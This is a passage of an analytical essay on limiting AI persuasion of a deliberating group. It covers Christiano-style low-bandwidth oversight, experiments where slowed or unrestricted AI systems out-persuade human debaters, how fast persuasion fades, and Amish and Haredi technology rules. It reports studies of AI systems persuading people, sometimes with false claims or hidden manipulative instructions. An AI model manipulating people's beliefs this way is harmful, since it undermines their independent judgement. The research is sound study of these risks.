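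William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, called a person who works under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer. He translated Christiano's figures into English text, putting the safe one at about ten words and the unsafe one at about 38. He also pointed out that if the possible messages are few enough to list, someone could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. That makes checking possible in principle. But anyone who doubts that a huge table of prepared answers could work out how much future deaths should count should have the same doubt about low-bandwidth people.

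### What small pieces leave out

Some abilities are lost when a task is split into small pieces. Dai gave the example of translation, where a person who speaks French and English well can translate a sentence without being able to state the rules she follows. If each of several helpers sees only a fragment, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group can only suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss. He called a person working under such limits an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions, and hoped that enough of them together could still reason their way to anything, partly by learning when to trust outside experts.

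Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that knowing how to help someone may be like knowing French. People guess what an ambiguous request means and what the person would mind, largely without knowing how they do it. He expected helpers who see only fragments to take words too literally and miss ambiguities. He did not think outside experts would solve the problem, because showing them large amounts of material at once risks corrupting them, while small amounts would not give the system the knowledge it needs.

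Christiano's best answer, quoted by Saunders, is a game in which two players disagree about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports the claim about the ears with simpler claims about lines and angles. If the disagreement narrows to a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest player could win quite easily, which would let a judge who sees almost none of the picture learn what it shows.

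The game works because everyone who looks at the pixel sees the same colour. Two people who disagree about whether a death in 2225 matters as much as one today can also break their reasons into simpler ones, but they may never reach a point that a third person can settle by looking. Some moral persuasion also depends on length. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned many Northern readers against slavery by having them follow its characters for hundreds of pages, and would have had little effect if each reader had received ten words of it. Saunders thought a low-bandwidth scheme would require people to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it out as explicit steps, and said this made him more nervous about Christiano's approach.

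### Slowing an AI to human speed

The closest experiment used much looser limits. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, paid online participants exchanged typed messages with a stranger about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether the stranger was a person or an AI system. They rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group talked with an AI system about a non-political topic.

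The human persuaders included debaters who had competed at world championships. They chose their issues, did research in advance, practised live and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems still moved people 6.0 percentage points further than the humans did. In the second study, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. After this coaching, the AI's lead was 4.1 points. No human persuader in either study did better than the AI.

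The AI's replies averaged 294 words and were sent almost at once, while the coached debaters wrote 59 words and took 110 seconds. The researchers then limited the AI's length and speed to match the debaters' in the first study. The models kept missing their target length, so the researchers reset the target every day until the average came close. Under these limits, the AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

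The best evidence that a rate limit weakens AI persuasion comes from an experiment in which the slowed AI was still as persuasive as elite debaters who had trained against it. Without limits, the AI moved opinion by about 13.9 points compared with the control group. Slowing it cut this by about 4 points, to nearly 10. An administrator who copied these limits would remove roughly three-tenths of the effect.

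The researchers changed length and delay together, so it is unclear which limit caused the effect. The comparison with humans also has a weakness. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers stopped the human persuaders from pasting anything or typing while they waited for an answer, which may have slowed them more than an ordinary chat would.

The experiment does not test Christiano's theory either, only the simpler idea that an AI system that says less persuades less. By Saunders's conversion, 55 words of English can form more than 10^40 different messages, which is far more than the number Christiano thought unsafe and too many for anyone to check in advance. A typical conversation contained several replies of that length.

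Professional persuaders did no better than debaters against an AI at full speed. In the third study, 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, fell 5.9 points short of the AI. In the fourth, the researchers gave volunteers a £1 bonus each, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. People gave 21 pence more than the control group after talking with the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The researchers did not slow the AI in either study, so it is unclear whether slowing it would have closed these gaps.

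An earlier test, *This House Debates AI*, produced a much closer contest. An older model, Meta's Llama 3.1, faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each, winning 51.2 per cent and ranking sixth of the 21 debaters. But five people rated each debate on who had argued better, so the results don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

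Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive than humans because it made more factual claims. Their software counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a group's average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far it shifted people's opinions. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and humans. They did not assign persuaders a number of claims to make, so something else that tends to accompany claims could explain part of the relationship. But many human persuaders said they had relied on stories and appeals to the listener's values, and these worked no better for them than facts did.

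The relationship between the number of claims and the persuasive effect is roughly logarithmic. Cutting the claims to a third was associated with a loss of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, a stricter cap that cut them to a third again, about four per conversation, would remove about 4 more points and leave an effect of 5 or 6, but nobody has tested a limit that tight.

The researchers could not tell why more claims persuade, and the effect of a cap depends on the reason. If each claim adds a little support, a cap weakens a persuader but also withholds support from views that deserve it. If people instead treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, a cap mostly removes an error. Or a persuader who makes many claims may be more likely to hit on the one that suits the listener. The mining company could then get around a cap by working out the right claim beforehand from what a participant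 has posted online.

There is some evidence against that last danger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave AI systems information about the people they were trying to persuade, such as their starting opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their politics. This increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point. But the company has far more information about each participant, and a year to use it.

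Choosing among drafts helped more, at least for some models. In the same 2025 experiments, the system drafted at least twelve replies, a second model predicted how much each would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This made freely downloadable models about 2.3 points more persuasive. One small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The most advanced commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. A word limit doesn't prevent this selection, since a company can generate a thousand 55-word drafts and send the best one. The slowed AI might also have been more persuasive with different instructions. The researchers had told it to persuade by giving information, the strategy that a length limit weakens most.

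When the AI was slowed, people rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower, on scales from 0 to 100. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 or 7 points. If the hundred participants want to know how fast economies grow or how long buried waste stays dangerous, a cap that removes two-thirds of the facts would deprive them of useful information. The slowed AI also seemed 7.5 points more human, which would help a company that wanted to pass an AI off as a human expert.

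People's ratings of their own learning are a poor guide to what they learned. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were linked just as strongly as accurate ones to people's sense of having learned a lot, and about as strongly to persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

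Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who sees the importance of facts as good news about human reasonableness. He has a point, since people who change their minds when they hear relevant facts are doing what Mill hoped they would. It would be better news if false claims were less persuasive, but in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

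So an administrator can't count on participants to use the extra minute and a half to spot false claims. A cap helps her more directly by leaving fewer claims for someone else to check. If each claim takes five minutes to check, 37 claims take about three hours and 12 take one. She could hold each conversation's claims until a checker had looked at them. This would be slow for the participant, but a staff of a few people could manage it. The checkers would need to be much better than the volunteers at telling true claims from false ones.

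### Text without conversation

A stricter rule would ban conversation and allow only posted text, as on the public board. The 2025 experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, suggest what this would achieve. Some participants read a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, while others talked with the same model. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 points (41 per cent) further than the message with GPT-4o, and 3.6 points (52 per cent) further with GPT-4.5.

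By these figures, a 200-word written message keeps about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. This reduction is close to the one from slowing the AI down, but the two results come from different models and issues, so adding them together would be misleading. It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the back-and-forth itself. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people who talked probably read far more than 200 words.

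Banning conversation also limits the participants, who can no longer ask what a post means or get an answer to an objection. A public board where both sides can reply to each other would restore some of that ability.

The 2026 paper cites well-powered studies of political persuasion by strangers that found only a small advantage for video over text. The bandwidth theory suggests a much larger difference, with pictures, sound and video far more dangerous than text. But the studies used ordinary political messages, and their results might not hold for a synthetic copy of a brother's voice.

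### A year of short messages

All these results come from brief encounters between strangers. The participants were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation in the policy studies lasted 14 minutes. Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

A limit on speed does little to limit how many claims a participant hears over a year. Suppose the company's slowed AI makes 12 claims in each conversation and talks with a participant every day. She will hear 4,380 claims in a year. An unrestricted AI that makes 37 claims per conversation but talks with her only once a month will make 444. When an AI can keep persuading someone for that long, the number of conversations matters more than the number of words per reply, so the administrator should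 cap the total number of claims.

An AI slowed to the pace of an expert would also still be more widely available than one. The canvassers in the experiments earned £140 an hour. At that rate, a daily 14-minute conversation with each of the hundred participants would cost about £1.2 million a year. The mining company might pay that to get the answer it wants, but most groups with an interest in the question could not afford it. Even a slow AI system would let nearly all of them try. After several months, participants would also be familiar with the company's system. Messages from people one already knows can be unusually effective, but no study in this group measured the effect of familiarity with an AI persuader.

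The largest gap in the evidence is on moral questions. The ten topics in the slowed-AI study were British policies, on which a persuader can offer plenty of facts. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, good reasons did not detectably strengthen a bare moral recommendation. If moral persuasion often works like that, a cap on claims would do little to weaken it. The two messages to the mother about her daughter are 37 and 35 words long, so both would pass a 55-word limit, and neither contains much to fact-check.

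## Whether AI persuasion fades, and what a delay buys

A word limit would let both messages through to the mother. But an administrator can also delay a message or the decision that follows it, and these two delays protect people in different ways.

Delaying a message is useful even if persuasion never fades, because the other side can use the time to write a reply. Participants can then see the photograph of the flooded village and the reply together.

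Delaying a decision improves it only if manipulation wears off faster than sound argument, and makes it worse if the argument wears off faster. Suppose a sound argument and a manipulative message have each moved a participant's preferred discount rate by one percentage point. If a month's wait removes 60 per cent of both shifts, 0.4 points of each remain, and the manipulation still affects her answer as much as the argument does. Most follow-up research measures how fast persuasion fades overall, so it doesn't show whether a delay would help.

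### What remains after a month, and after ten

In the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted British adults again one month after GPT-4o had argued with them about politics. They found that 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in another.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with AI systems, debaters and canvassers. For the policy questions, 2,782 of them rated the same statements again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 per cent of the original, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the margin of error on the human figure allows a remaining effect of up to 1.9 points. That would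 be a quarter of the humans' original effect, a larger share than the AI systems' 14 per cent.

The researchers found no sign that AI persuasion fades faster, though they had some reason to expect it. Long, rapid messages leave people little time to argue back, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The researchers also point out that an effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come from people telling them what they wanted to hear. They had not registered the follow-up in advance, and about a third of the original participants did not take part, though people who had talked with AI systems returned as often as people who had talked with humans.

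Waiting did shrink the AI's advantage, from 5.6 points to 1.5. A long delay would therefore help a good deal if an administrator's main worry is that the mining company can afford a better persuader than its critics can. In the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated.

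These results do not fit a steady rate of fading. If 39 per cent of an effect survived each month, 0.39^10, or less than 0.01 per cent, would remain after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. The researchers found that 14 per cent remained, which suggests that part of the effect disappears quickly and part hardly fades at all.

Suppose that 14 per cent of the initial effect is permanent. For 39 per cent to remain after one month, the rest must shrink each month to about 29 per cent of its previous size. The total left would then be 21 per cent after two months and 16 per cent after three. Waiting one month would remove most of the effect that will ever fade, and waiting a year would remove little more than waiting three months. This curve is only a rough guide because it combines two experiments that used different models and issues. The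 figures would also fit an effect that fades more and more slowly without ever stopping.

An average also doesn't show who stayed persuaded. Perhaps everyone kept a seventh of the shift, or perhaps one person in seven kept all of it and the others went back to their old opinions. In the second case, about fourteen of the hundred participants would be as persuaded after a long wait as on the first day.

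### Facts, feelings and stories

Some changes in belief last much longer than changes in political opinion. The best-known case is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They had about two thousand Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months," according to the result Nieman Lab quoted at the time. The 2024 figures need some caution, because the study's page on the Dryad data archive has carried correction files since 29 September 2026 and gives 2,044 people in the main analyses, where the original summary gave 2,190.

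Feelings seem to fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy, which made them feel warmer towards Republicans. A week later, 924 of the 1,104 participants answered again, and about 21 per cent of the effect remained.

One study suggests that the effects of evidence do not outlast those of mood, so an administrator could not rely on a delay to separate them. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, tested a chatbot built on the older model GPT-3.5 that discussed free trade and legal markets for kidneys. The chatbot used arguments about consequences, arguments about duties, emotional appeals or stories. Most of the changes in opinion lasted a week, but only the stories still had an effect after seven weeks.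 Across all the approaches combined, some change remained after eighteen weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

If this pattern is general, a participant who waits seven weeks may still be influenced by the stories she heard but not by the arguments. The mining company would then do best to tell her about a village that its jobs rescued. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two topics, and a detectable effect for stories but not for arguments does not prove that the effect of stories lasts longer. Stories are also not always more manipulative than arguments, as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* shows.

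### Moral judgements after two weeks

Of these follow-ups, only the Hong Kong experiment asked people how wrong an act was. Of its 53 participants, 47 rated the same acts again 14 to 16 days later. The average rating had risen from 4.4 straight after the conversation to 4.7 where the chatbot had urged strictness, and had fallen from 7.1 to 7.0 where it had urged leniency. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening, and contrast it with earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days.

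The growth could be due to chance, since ratings two weeks after the conversation did not differ statistically significantly from those straight after it in either direction. The figures for strictness also come from only 26 people, because the others had not rated any of the discussed acts below 5.

The experiment used a within-subject design, comparing each person with themselves. Everyone discussed four acts with the persuading chatbot and, after rating four other acts, chatted with a neutral one about subjects such as cats and dogs. This design gets a lot of information from few people. But participants spent five minutes thinking about each act they discussed with the persuading chatbot and no time thinking about the others, and thinking about an act may by itself change its rating.

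The two-week gap also makes the results harder to interpret. Within the session, ratings of the acts that nobody argued about hardly moved, perhaps because people remembered their answers from five minutes earlier. By the follow-up, the ones that had started above 5 had fallen too, in the usual drift towards the middle. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed roughly where they were, so the difference between the two sets narrowed. Teng and colleagues read this as persuasion that lasted while other ratings drifted. It could equally mean that the chatbot brought forward a change that was coming anyway. Their tests for drift compare the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but the case for a delay depends on whether the pushed ratings moved further than similar unpushed ones between the first and the third.

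The chatbot also shifted how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, but after two weeks this effect was no larger than that of the neutral conversations. A change in judgement can evidently last longer than its effect on what people would do about it, or fade sooner. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI characters talked with people about sustainable shopping, and warns that a conversation about packaging may go on affecting product choices without an equally lasting effect on wider environmental beliefs. A participant's discount rate might therefore return to its old value while her general view of future people stays changed.

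| Study | What the AI tried to change | People followed up | Interval | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political opinions | British adults | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political opinions | 2,782 online participants | 5 to 10 months | 14 per cent |
| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Americans who believed it | 2 months | All, before the 2026 correction |
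| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth towards Republicans | 924 Democrats | 1 week | About 21 per cent |
| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility | 346 adults | 2 weeks | All |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of wrongdoing | 47 people in Hong Kong | 2 weeks | No detectable loss, but similar ratings drifted too |

### Waiting while the messages keep coming

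All the studies in the table followed people after a single session or a short series, but the mining company has a year. Suppose its AI system talks with a participant once a month, each conversation moves her by 12.9 points, and 39 per cent of the accumulated shift remains by the next. After two conversations she has moved 17.9 points, and after three 19.9. The total settles near 21 points just after each conversation (12.9 divided by 0.61) and about 8 points just before the next one. A month's delay before she records her answer protects her only if the company stops talking to her during that month.

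This gets worse if 14 per cent of each conversation's effect never fades. Each conversation then adds about 1.8 lasting points, and twelve add nearly 22. Real effects would probably level off, since the company's system would run out of new claims and the scale ends at 100. It is also unclear whether a twelfth conversation persuades as well as a first.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 770 Italian adults who each talked with one of four AI systems once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person discussed the same subject every week, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they said how far it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments.

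The data cannot show how much persuasion fades. Carrillo and colleagues describe the dataset without reporting how opinions developed, and the study had no comparison group that talked about something else. They told the systems to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to persuade them of a chosen position. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 finished every session and passed the quality checks, and these people may enjoy debating an AI more than most. But researchers can use the transcripts to see whether people report less change in the fourth week than in the first.

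For the hundred participants, the sensible rule is a period without outside messages before they answer. The administrator could stop the messages at the end of the ninth month and collect answers at the end of the twelfth. This is a longer version of the French election silence, and it has the same gap. Participants can still talk to each other, so anyone the company has convinced can repeat its arguments at dinner every evening.

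### Warnings that wear off first

Sometimes a message persuades people more after a delay, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested how an American army film, *The Battle of Britain*, affected soldiers' opinions. On some questions the film had a larger effect after nine weeks than after five days. They suggested that soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda, and later remembered its claims but not why they had distrusted it.

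The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce. In 1974 Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald failed to find it in a series of experiments and asked whether the idea should be abandoned. In 1988 Greenwald, Anthony Pratkanis and others found it reliably under narrower conditions, especially when people learned that they should distrust a message only after reading it. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín also found that this order mattered, and that the effect appeared mainly when both the message and the reason for distrust made a strong initial impression.

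These conditions suggest which warnings are risky. The plain AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested gave no protection, so there was none to wear off, although nearly 98 per cent of the people who saw the label could recall it afterwards. Quoting the chatbot's hidden instructions did give protection, which could wear off if people forget the instructions and remember the arguments. An administrator who reveals that a message was manipulative after participants have read it, then makes them wait a month to calm down, comes close to creating the conditions that produce a sleeper effect.

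The remedy is to repeat the warning on the day of the decision. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some listeners of a speaker's identity three weeks after the talk, and the speaker's good or bad reputation affected their opinions again. Participants could therefore receive a list of who sent each message and what checkers found wrong with it, along with their answer form. The sleeper effect does not explain the Hong Kong results very well, because those participants had no reason to distrust the chatbot in the first place.

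### Cooling-off periods

Some laws make people wait in case they are acting on impulse, and the results depend on which feeling the wait is meant to let pass. Several American states make people wait a few days for a handgun. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that these laws reduce gun homicides by about 17 per cent. Rage can pass within days, and a buyer who has calmed down may no longer want to use the gun.

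Waiting periods in consumer law have worked less well. Since the 1970s a federal rule has given Americans three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that must offer such periods and reported in 2014 that their customers rarely cancel. Perhaps most buyers are content, but the rule also depends on the buyer to notice a mistake and act on it. A participant whom the company has persuaded will not notice anything wrong. Her new answer could instead lapse after the wait unless she confirms it and writes down her reasons again without looking at the old ones.

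In the ultimatum game, an experiment on fairness, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that people who had to wait about ten minutes before answering rejected far fewer unfair offers. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz found that a 24-hour wait reduced rejections when the stake was lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when it was a small amount of cash.

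It is debatable whether the people who waited judged better. They went home with more money, but they also let someone treat them unfairly. The delay weakened their anger at an unfair offer, which is an improvement only if that anger was a distortion rather than a correct moral response. Similarly, a participant who has read about people living beside leaking waste may be less angry a month later, and the administrator has no neutral way to decide whether the calmer answer is the right one.

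### Comparing sound and misleading arguments

No study in this group compares how quickly the effects of sound and misleading moral arguments fade. *The Hidden Puppet Master* measured beliefs only straight after the manipulative conversations and leaves follow-ups over days or weeks to future work. The closest comparison is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), in which Costello and colleagues had AI systems argue for conspiracy theories with some people and against them with others. When the systems were free to lie, the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the theories, although doing so produced more of the very large changes in belief. Correcting the false arguments afterwards reversed their effect, which is a reason to include replies in a waiting period.

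A similar experiment could use the discount rate. An AI system would argue for a higher rate to half the participants and for a lower rate to the other half. Within each half, some people would hear only accurate claims and valid reasoning, and others would hear an argument with one planted fault, such as a false statistic or a word that changes meaning partway through. Because the AI would give both sound and faulty arguments for each rate, the researchers would not need to know which rate is right. A comparison group would talk about something else.

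The researchers would need a separate pilot to choose sound and faulty arguments that are equally persuasive at the start. Each person would give one later answer, after a week, a month or ten months, so that nobody could repeat an earlier one. Finally, the researchers would reveal any fault and ask people whether they were glad to have heard the argument. A decision delay makes sense if the effect of the faulty arguments fades faster. If both effects fade at the same rate, a delay helps only by giving time for replies to the arguments.

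Suppose sound and faulty arguments both move people 12.9 points at first, and a month later half of the effect remains for the sound arguments and a quarter for the faulty ones. The difference would be about 3.2 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If perhaps 20 per cent of the effect remained for sound arguments and 10 per cent for faulty ones after ten months, they would need about 3,800 in each group.

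The researchers would also have to leave people misled until they have given their last answer, because correcting them sooner would spoil the measurement. Leaving people misled about a discount rate for a month seems tolerable if they are corrected afterward, but ten months is harder to defend. The researchers could drop the ten-month group without much loss to the hundred participants, whose year is too short for a ten-month wait.

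## What communities that restrict technology show

A year is also too short to show how insulation affects people who grow up under it. The Old Order Amish of North America have restricted their use of cars, public electricity and household telephones for about a century, and many Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews in Israel use only phones approved by a committee of rabbis. Both groups offer some evidence on whether people can limit outside influence for generations and still judge for themselves.

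### How an Amish district decides

Elizabethtown College's *Frequently Asked Questions* counts about 411,000 Amish people in 3,115 church districts, each typically with 20 to 40 households. Every district has its own Ordnung, a body of mostly unwritten rules on subjects such as dress, leisure and technology. According to the college's *Regulations*, people promise to obey the Ordnung when they are baptized into the church, and members affirm it twice a year, before communion.

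Among the Amish, a decision about a new device often starts with someone using it. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, gave Quartz the example of a man who gets fed up with his axe and buys a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but nobody stops him. By the time the district discusses chainsaws at its next half-yearly council, people have seen what the saw did for him. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, says in Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) that the Amish ask whether a technology will strengthen their life together or tear it down.

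Kevin Kelly describes a more formal trial in The Technium's *Amish Hackers*. A member who wants to try a new technology asks his bishop's permission, and the bishop agrees on condition that he give it up if the church decides against it. Some Amish got credit cards, for example, but a few farmers ran up debts that their relatives had to help pay, so the elders ruled against the cards. Wetmore says no rule prohibits new technology in advance, whereas Kelly says the Amish start by refusing it. Both may be right, since districts differ.

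An Amish bishop has less power than outsiders tend to assume. The historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that a bishop cannot decide for the church, and every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. But the bishop manages the agenda, so he can slow a change by keeping it off, or let it spread by ignoring it. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* adds that members who feel strongly can put considerable pressure on him.

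The Amish response to the telephone is a longer-running example. In the early 1900s some Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip over the lines caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the households collectively disconnected their phones. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) reports that disputes about the telephone cut some of the county's Amish and Old Order Mennonites off from their churches. Families still occasionally needed to call a doctor or feed merchant, so groups of them put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. The long walk kept people to essential calls, Kelly observes, so nobody had to enforce a limit on use.

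Mobile phones let people make calls without walking to a phone. According to a story Kelly heard, the first people to ask for them were two ministers who also worked as building contractors, and their bishops told them to leave the phones in their drivers' vans. Phones with internet access alarmed people more. Nolt describes an Amish businessman who had given up his own mobile and, in 2014, told young people in Lancaster County that people cannot make good choices consistently on their own, and that a phone in a pocket hides a person's choices from anyone who might help. Some districts have since replaced mobiles with cordless phones that run off a wireless box. These carry calls but no texts or internet, and they are hard to hide.

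The Amish seem to judge technology quite well by their own values. Districts reach different answers, reverse themselves, and pay attention to what a device does. Kelly found elders who favoured genetically modified corn because fewer stalks fell over, which let families keep harvesting without expensive machinery.

But this method relies on people being able to see the harm. People notice debt and gossip within a few months, but they may not notice a change in someone's moral judgement, as the Hong Kong experiment suggested. If five of the hundred participants tried an AI adviser for six months, the other ninety-five would have little to review unless they could read the conversations. The administrator could put the adviser in a common room and let everyone read its transcripts, though people might then stop asking it anything embarrassing.

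The Amish also watch how technology affects outsiders. When Wetmore asked an Amish man why he didn't drive, the man asked whether Wetmore knew his neighbours' names, and Wetmore admitted that he didn't. A district can refuse cars based on the experience of people who adopted them.

### Who stays, and whether they chose to

On average, about 85 per cent of Amish young people eventually join the church, according to Elizabethtown College. Cory Anderson, a demographer at Penn State, gives the same figure for retention and says even fewer people seem to have left in recent years. Wetmore told Quartz that the rate had risen from 75 to 95 per cent since the 1960s and 1970s. Local rates vary widely. In the Geauga settlement in Ohio, Greksa (2002) found that the share of adult children leaving the church fell from about 30 per cent of those born in the late 1920s to 5 per cent of those born in the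 1960s.

Before deciding whether to join the church, Amish young people go through Rumspringa, or "running around". From about the age of 16, they spend weekends with their friends, and most of those who join are baptized between 18 and 21. Wetmore says that some take a job at McDonald's or buy a used car during this time, so those who join are making "an informed decision".

*The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* notes that Amish young people usually spend Rumspringa with other Amish youth. Their schooling ends at eighth grade, when they are about 14, usually in a private school with one or two rooms. A nineteen-year-old may therefore know how outsiders spend a Saturday night but not what it would be like to train as a nurse. Few would give up their family, their first language and a way of life they understand for one they have only visited.

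The consequences of leaving also depend on when someone leaves. The church does not shun people who leave before baptism. It may excommunicate and shun those who leave afterwards, although accounts differ on how harshly. Wetmore says nobody in the community may ever speak to them again. Elizabethtown College describes milder practices, such as refusing to eat at the same table, and says those who confess can return. People who are baptized in effect bind themselves indefinitely, and most do so by 21.

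Retention therefore reflects both approval of Amish life and the difficulty of leaving. The number of outsiders who join is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anderson found that only 154 had joined in the past 70 or 80 years, but they had to learn a dialect and a new way of life, so the low number is weak evidence that everyone else had considered Amish life and found it worse.

Growth is no better as a sign of good judgement, because a view can spread through large families whatever its merits. The Amish population has doubled in twenty years with almost no converts. Anderson calculates that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children. If 85 per cent of them stay, about five remain Amish.

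### Children who never agreed

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned children born into communities that restrict technology. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers from Amish communities, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to any school after eighth grade. They believed high school would expose the children to worldly values at the age when they should be learning Amish work and habits. A local court fined each father five dollars.

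The United States Supreme Court ruled for the fathers, with Chief Justice Warren Burger writing that the state had violated their freedom of religion. Wisconsin argued that children who later left the Amish would be poorly prepared. Burger called this speculative, since Amish teenagers learned practical skills and one or two more years of school would add little. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but stressed that a state may legitimately prepare children for a life different from their parents'.

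Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the case concerned "the future of the student, not the future of the parents". He argued that a child who wanted to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs were against going to high school. Douglas accepted the ruling for her father and wanted a lower court to hear from the other two children. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nobody had shown that any child disagreed with their parents.

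Douglas's remedy is better than asking nobody, but it has the weakness of every test that questions people after someone has influenced them. A fifteen-year-old who has heard one view of high school all her life will probably repeat it when she testifies in her father's case. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested a stricter standard, arguing that children have a right to an open future, which adults hold in trust for them, so education should leave them as many opportunities as possible when they grow up.

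Amish parents can object that high school also closes off a future. The sociologist John Hostetler testified for the defence that compulsory high school could destroy the Old Order Amish community, and a child cannot choose a way of life that no longer exists. No upbringing keeps every option equally open, but an Amish teenager with a high-school diploma can return to farming more easily than someone with eight years of schooling can become an oceanographer.

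Christiano imagines people who deliberate for a generation in isolation and raise children there. Those children would know only what their parents' filters let through. They would need schooling in what the community had decided to keep out, and a way to leave before anyone asked them for a lasting commitment. These problems would not arise for a group of a hundred adults who volunteer for a year.

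### The kosher phone

Israel's Haredi rabbis first banned the internet completely, then allowed filtered access on home computers because people needed it to earn a living, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*. They refused to accept smartphones. Their central body for phones, the Rabbinical Committee for Communications, worked with Israel's three major mobile companies to create a "kosher" phone with no internet or video.

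The committee also decides which numbers those phones can reach. Yoaz Hendel, then communications minister, complained that it gave no reasons and heard no appeals. He cited a kosher pizza shop that could not find out why the committee had blocked its number (newspaper report reposted by Dus Iz Nies, 2021). By contrast, an Amish farmer who loses a vote has heard the discussion that led to it.

Kosher phone numbers have recognisable digits, so anyone who receives a call can tell whether the caller uses an approved line. *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, from the Jerusalem policy institute JPPI, says that people with other numbers cannot send their children to Haredi schools and have worse marriage prospects. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, by Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann, describes kosher numbers as a tool of surveillance and control.

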